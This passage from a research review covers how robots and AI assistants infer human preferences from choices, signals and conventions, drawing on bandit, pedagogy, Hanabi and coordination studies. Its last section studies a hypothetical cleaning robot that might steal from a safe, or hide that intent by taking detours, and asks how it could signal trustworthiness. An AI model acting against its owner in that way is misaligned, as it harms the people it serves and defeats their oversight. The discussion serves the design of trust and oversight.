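People came closer to the rule in *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents*, where 36 participants played a competitive game. They repeated their choice after 44 per cent of wins and changed it after 74 per cent of losses, compared with the 33 and 67 per cent expected from random play. Competing players have a reason to be unpredictable, so these results may not apply to someone with a helpful partner.

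The table shows how much a stay or switch would reveal about the previous outcome, if good and bad outcomes were equally common and the observer knew the average rates.

| | Stays after a good outcome | Stays after a bad outcome | Information per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact win-stay-lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 36 people in a competitive game | 44% | 26% | 0.025 bits |
| 851 people | 54% | 56% | 0.0004 bits |

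Suppose a person at the desk behaved like the average player in the competitive game. If the window gives a good day 80 per cent of the time and the wall 40 per cent, they would stay after 40 per cent of days at the window and 33 per cent of days at the wall. The robot would need about 370 days at each layout for this difference to reach twice its standard error. If it could see the rewards directly, it would need about 10 days at each.

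If the person instead behaved like the average of the 851 people, they would stay at the wall slightly more often. A robot that assumed they were following win-stay-lose-shift would then choose the worse layout in the long run.

Some people may be much easier to read than the average person. Among the 851 people, the standard deviation was about 20 percentage points for staying after a reward and 17 for switching after a loss. Someone one standard deviation above average on both would reveal about 0.09 bits per choice, roughly 200 times as much as someone with average rates. A helper might therefore do much better by learning each person's habits first.

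The size of the reward can also affect the choice to stay. In *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, each extra unit of reward reduced the odds of switching by about 0.5 per cent. If that held over a range of 100 units, the odds of switching would be about 39 per cent lower after the largest reward than after the smallest. This resembles the graded version of the rule, in which a person stays more often after better days.

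People can also follow rules such as win-stay-lose-shift on purpose. In *Deliberately making miskates*, participants tried to raise or lower their win rate by repeating or changing their choices. When trying to win, they were less consistent at staying after a win than at switching after one (correlations of 0.71 and 0.87), although this difference was not significant in a later experiment. The paper found no evidence that win-stay-lose-shift comes more naturally than the opposite rule, so someone who wanted to use it as a signal might need practice.

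### Switching for a helper

The bandit study by Pandya and colleagues is closer to the situation at the desk, because it paired people with a program that suggested arms. When they played alone, the 52 participants had an average regret of 23, about the same as the best two programs. Twenty-one of them tried nearly all the arms and then settled on one or two. The other 31 kept exploring, and spread their pulls almost as widely as if they had chosen at random among five of the six arms.

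These styles affected which program helped people most. Of the people who settled down, 57 per cent got their best score with a program that explored first and then became greedy. Of those who kept exploring, 39 per cent did best with a program that picked a random arm 10 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent did best with the one that became greedy. Pandya and colleagues sorted people into these groups by hand, so the percentages may depend on where they divided the groups.

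A helper inferring rewards from choices would also have to allow for these styles. If someone in the first group keeps pulling the same arm late in the game, they have probably settled on it. Their early switches, however, may be part of a plan to try every arm, regardless of the reward from the last pull.

The programs in this study already knew the rewards, however, so participants had no reason to signal them.

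None of these studies tests whether people switch differently when a helper needs to learn from their choices, or measures how well an observer can infer real people's preferences from their switches after a disappointment. The experiments on showing and gesture make deliberate switching plausible, but their participants already knew what they wanted to convey. A bandit player is still learning which arm is best, and switching to inform a helper might interfere with that learning.

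Researchers could test this directly by giving people a bandit task whose rewards only they can see. Some would play alone, some with an onlooker who could only watch, and some with a helper who could choose arms for them. If people switched arms more reliably after bad results only when playing with the helper, they would probably be doing it to inform the helper. If they also did so with the onlooker, they might just be reacting to being watched.

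## When the observer misreads the signal

A person who changes the desk layout after every bad day helps the robot only if the robot interprets the change correctly. Chan and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by pairing each trained observer with signallers it had not been trained on. The observer trained for win-stay-lose-shift had added 3.75 units of reward over 50 rounds. When the observer treated the same signaller as a noisily optimal expert, who knows the payoffs from the start, the signaller ended up 1.97 units worse off than when playing alone.

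### A learner taken for an expert

A simple way to help an expert is to pull the arm they have suggested most often. Experts suggest the best arm more than any other, so their occasional mistakes soon stop affecting which arm is pulled. Chan and colleagues prove that with this strategy, the team's total expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

This method can get stuck with a win-stay-lose-shift signaller. Suppose there are four layouts and the robot keeps setting up one that gives a good day only 30 per cent of the time. The person suggests that layout again after 30 per cent of days, and each of the other three after about 23 per cent. The poor layout is still the most common suggestion, so the robot keeps using it, even though the person asks for something else 70 per cent of the time. The robot can get stuck on any layout that gives a good day more than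 a quarter of the time.

A greedy learner, who always suggests the arm with the best record so far, can get stuck too. If the window starts with a few unlucky days, the person starts suggesting the wall. Once the robot follows, neither of them gets any new evidence about the window, so its record never improves. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen often enough to keep average regret above zero. Unlike an expert's slips, which are independent of one another, a learner's early mistake can persist when the robot copies it.

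The paper also gives a remedy, in which the observer reserves some rounds for trying each arm, makes these rounds rarer over time, and otherwise pulls the arm suggested most often. Average regret then falls to zero for any signaller who suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other arm. The guarantee does not cover win-stay-lose-shift, which ignores everything before the latest outcome.

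The table shows how much reward each trained observer added or lost with four kinds of learner.

| Observer trained to help | Win-stay-lose-shift | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | −0.60 | 0.66 | −1.19 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.33 | 1.76 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.80 | −2.18 | 0.60 | 2.51 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.44 | 2.43 |
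| Gittins index | −2.21 | −0.11 | −1.53 | 0.74 |
| Noisily optimal expert | −1.97 | −3.95 | −0.19 | 1.28 |

Only the observer trained with epsilon-greedy learners helped all four learners, perhaps because an epsilon-greedy learner usually suggests the arm with the best record, as many sensible learners do. That observer added 1.29 units on average across the four, compared with 0.66 for the observer trained with win-stay-lose-shift. It would be a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know how a person learns, though it lowered the reward of the near-optimal Gittins player by 1.09. These learners are all simple programs, and people may learn in ways that none of them resembles.

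### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

An observer can also be wrong about whether the signaller is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

In the paper's example, a robot watches someone walk and has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed, and both routes are equally good. A literal person who doesn't mind people walking on the grass takes either route half the time. A pedagogic person with the same view always takes the grass, to show that it is allowed. Anyone who objects to walking on the grass takes the pavement.

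Suppose the grass is equally likely at first to be allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot lowers its probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because it expects that a person who allowed the grass would have walked on it.

Suppose crossing the grass earns 3 units if it is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't, while taking the pavement earns nothing. The literal robot crosses even after seeing the person take the pavement, because it still believes there is a 1/3 chance that crossing is allowed, which gives an expected payoff of 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. The pedagogic robot crosses only if it saw the person cross.

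| Average reward | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The payoff is 1.00 when the observer reads a pedagogic person literally and 0.75 when the observer reads a literal person as pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove in three steps that the first figure can never be lower than the second in any game where both players receive the same payoff.

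1. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, so a pedagogic robot cannot do better with that person.
2. The pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot.
3. Putting these together, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

The theorem compares teams with different people in them, so we can't use it alone to decide which robot to build. In the example, if a share *p* of people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot earns 0.75 + 0.75*p* on average and the literal robot earns 1. The pedagogic robot is therefore the better choice when more than a third of people are pedagogic.

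Milli and Dragan therefore used data from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, in which some people just crossed a grid and others also showed a learner which colours were safe. Each robot had to pick the true reward function from eight candidates. The pedagogic robot did worse than the literal one when people were just doing the task. It also did slightly worse when they were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant.

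One reason is that people vary. Of those asked to teach, only 70 per cent behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways.

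Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not improve its guesses either. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small example, adapted here to the desk. Three people prefer the window, and one of them asks for a lamp. Six prefer the wall, and two of them ask for a lamp. In an accurate model, a third of each group asks, so a robot that considers the two preferences equally likely learns nothing about them from a request. If the model instead wrongly assumes that two-thirds of the wall group ask, the robot concludes, correctly, that two-thirds of the people who ask prefer the wall.

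The false model does better here because it cancels out another mistake, the robot's assumption that the two preferences are equally common. A robot with the right starting probabilities would do better with the accurate model. Designers should therefore test how well a robot infers people's rewards, not just how well it predicts their actions.

### The cooking experiment

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, the signaller's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's rule for interpreting it. They simulated games with three ingredients and four recipes, and counted how often the pair made the right dish. The table covers humans who carry out their strategy without errors.

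| Robot expects | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, no errors | 100% | 74% |
| Pedagogic human, some errors | 100% | 69% |
| Literal human, no errors | 100% | 70% |
| Literal human, some errors | 75% | 67% |
| Average | 94% | 70% |

When the humans themselves made errors, the averages were 91 per cent for pedagogic humans and 41 per cent for literal ones. Informative choices were therefore more robust to mistakes.

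These results fit Milli and Dragan's theorem. A literal robot succeeded every time with an error-free pedagogic human, while a pedagogic robot succeeded 74 per cent of the time with a literal human. The theorem implies that a literal robot should do at least as well with a literal human as a pedagogic robot does. It succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, but the small difference is probably due to chance.

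The two papers are also about different questions. The averages of 94 and 70 per cent show what a team gains when the human teaches, while Milli and Dragan's data concern the risk to a robot of assuming that people teach. More informative behaviour can therefore help even if the robot should not count on it. The simulated teachers also followed their strategy exactly, whereas the people in the tile experiment often did not.

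Some signals work only if the robot expects them. In the cooking game, when the choice is between soup and a sandwich, the best strategy is for the human to add tomatoes for soup and do nothing for a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress towards either dish, so a robot that expects efficient cooking has no reason to connect it with sandwiches. The team always made the right dish with the best pair of strategies, but failed in up to half of the games when the human cooked as if alone and the robot expected this.

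A small pilot with real people gave some support to pedagogic robots, which expect the person to teach them. Twelve participants cooked with a pedagogic robot and with one that didn't expect teaching, and they knew which was which. The pedagogic robot had a clear advantage only in the hardest version, with five recipes. Ten of the twelve preferred it. The task lasted only two steps and most participants had technical backgrounds, so teaching well may have been easier for them than usual. Many also said they had behaved the same way with both robots.

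### Learning a shared rule

Partners who meet repeatedly can learn what each other's actions mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how this happens in their repeated game between a human and an assistant.

The human's algorithm uses past preferences to plan a good pair of strategies, one for each player, and the human follows their own. The assistant never sees the plan. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action to find which response earns the most. If the human kept changing what an action meant, the assistant could never learn the best response to it. The human therefore changes strategy rarely, and the assistant uses learning methods that can recover when the best response changes.

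The team's regret combines what the planned strategies lose and what the assistant loses while catching up with them. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the planned strategies lose about √T over T rounds and change about √T times. The assistant loses about √(T × S) catching up with S changes, so with S ≈ √T, teams without a code have regret of about T^(3/4). A code removes most of this second loss, leaving regret of about √T.

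With or without a code, efficient algorithms can guarantee only 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best reward. The limit arises because the assistant can have only one response to each human action, so the team must choose a small set of action-response pairs to serve many preferences. Each new pair adds less when the existing ones already serve most preferences well. The proof assumes that RP and NP differ, meaning that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

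Unlike the observer in the assistive bandit, the assistant must see the reward for each response it chooses, though not the rewards other responses would have earned. The human knows the preference, so they can calculate the reward for every response. In the desk example, the person would have to give the robot a comfort score every evening, though they might be able to stop once the robot had learned how their suggestions relate to good and bad days.

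### Conventions that fail with new partners

A signalling rule that works perfectly between two partners may be useless with a third. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, isolate this problem in a game where the signaller sees a cat or a dog and the observer must name it. A correct guess earns the team 10 units and a wrong one loses 10. The signaller can turn a light on or off without penalty, or take a 5-unit penalty to remove a wall so that the observer sees the animal. Either player can also give up for a small reward.

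"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well if both players use the same rule. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5. If both players use the same rule with probability *p*, and the observer guesses after seeing the light, using the light earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger, *p* is about one half, so the signaller should remove the wall, which nobody can misread.

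Language models often chose the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted "on" as dog, and each treated its own rule as the natural one. Two smaller models found the best strategy. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared set of general principles for coordination that didn't refer to any particular game, the models consistently removed the wall.

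The same problem appears on a larger scale in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, and use these to play cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game. Programs that train only with copies of themselves develop private conventions, in which a hint conveys more than its literal meaning.

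Researchers have tried several ways to prevent arbitrary conventions, which Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, summarise:

- *Other-Play* uses the game's symmetries during training. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, for example, so a convention that gives red a special meaning would stop working when the colours were relabelled. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance.
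- *Off-belief learning* interprets past actions as if a fixed reference player had chosen them. At the first level, that player acts at random, so a hint conveys little beyond its literal content. Each later level uses the previous one as its reference player. The method requires a simulator and a lot of computation.
- *Extra randomness* during training can also discourage arbitrary choices, but in some games the amount required lowers the score.

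Chirra and colleagues also tested coding agents, which are language models that write a program and improve it by running it. An agent could test its program against copies of that program or partners it wrote itself, but had no access to programs from other runs. The table gives two-player Hanabi scores with four kinds of partner.

| Training method | A copy | A separately trained player | Bots that imitate people | A bot that follows written human conventions |
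|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same model, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by that model's programs | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

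Extra randomness almost eliminated the loss from pairing separately trained players, but with bots that imitate people, these players did even worse than players trained by ordinary self-play did. Agreement among programs trained in the same way is therefore weak evidence that people will understand them. Giving the coding agent a description of the human conventions raised its score with the convention-following bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

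Coding agents also wrote programs that form conventions during play. In two kitchens of the game Overcooked V2 that require this, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored −81 and −30 with separately trained partners, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 and 218. Programs by weaker models did worse. The programs may agree partly because the models share knowledge from their training, although programs by different models also worked well together.

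Scores don't show which signals people use or where they misread them. To measure this, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate how often each card would fail if hints carried only their literal meaning. For example, if the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three are playable, the literal chance of failure is 5/8. If players fail less often than calculated, their partners' choices must have conveyed more than the hints' literal meaning.

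| Player and partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a person | 31% | 5% |
| Person with "Full", an AI that reasons about intentions | 39% | 14% |
| Person with "Intentional", an AI that hints according to what it wants the person to do | 38% | 18% |
| Person with "Outer", an AI that does neither | 41% | 34% |

People sometimes played a card that no hint had pointed to. With human partners, these plays failed 22 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 69 per cent. With AI partners, they failed 84 per cent of the time, more than the predicted 72 per cent. People may have been applying conventions that the AI did not share, and so saw meaning in hints that had none.

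*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares people with players trained by off-belief learning. In most common situations, the two groups benefited similarly from conventions. They differed most on indirect hints, where a hint about one card leads the partner to play another. After indirect colour hints, people failed 61 percentage points less often than a literal reading of the hints predicted, compared with 14 points for the most advanced off-belief players. The human games came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so casual players may use such hints less.

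### When interests diverge

In an assistance game, the signaller has no reason to mislead the observer, because both players receive the same reward. If their rewards differ, the signaller may gain by giving the observer a false belief. Suppose two colleagues share the desk, and the robot wants to maximise their total comfort. One prefers the window by 2 units a day, and the other prefers the wall by 3. If both behave honestly, the robot chooses the wall. But if the first colleague behaves as if they preferred the window by 5, the robot chooses the window. The first colleague then gains 2 units a day, and the total falls by 1. A robot that expects such exaggeration can't trust either colleague's signals about how much they care.

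The robot can trust a signal again if sending it requires a sacrifice that is worthwhile for an honest signaller but not for a dishonest one. Suppose anyone who claims a preference of 5 must do a daily chore that feels like a loss of 3 units. Someone who gains 5 from the window would accept the chore, but someone who gains 2 would not. If the chore felt like a loss of only 1 unit, both would accept it and the robot would learn nothing.

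In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) apply this idea to people who suspect a robot of harmful intentions. Their example is a cleaning robot that might steal valuables from a safe. The robot could not reassure a suspicious owner just by saying that it means no harm. They also note a concern that AI is making many signals easier to produce, and therefore less reliable.

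Rani and colleagues compare two strategies. In preemptive commitment, the robot removes its own ability to do harm as soon as possible, for instance by locking the door to the room with the safe. In legible avoidance, it keeps away from the valuables while still completing its task. The robot chooses actions that a thief would be unlikely to take, provided its task reward does not fall below a minimum.

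A lock that the robot cannot undo protects the owner whatever the robot intended. Keeping away from the safe is weaker evidence that the robot won't steal, because a patient thief could also take a detour and come back later. But sometimes the robot has no way to commit itself, and if it can always return to the safe, no action rules out theft.

Rani and colleagues tested both strategies with 30 people, who watched simulated robots sent by an unknown person and could stop any robot they thought might damage a valuable item.

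| | Most efficient behaviour | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent to do damage (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Overall trust (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Participants who stopped the robot | 13% | 27% | 7% |

People saw significantly less harmful intent in the robot that kept away, but the differences in overall trust were not significant. Eight people stopped the robot that used preemptive commitment, and two stopped the one that kept its distance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were alarmed because the commitment strategy first brought the robot closer to the valuable item. The participants had little at stake in these simple simulations, and might have been more cautious if they could have lost something by making a mistake.
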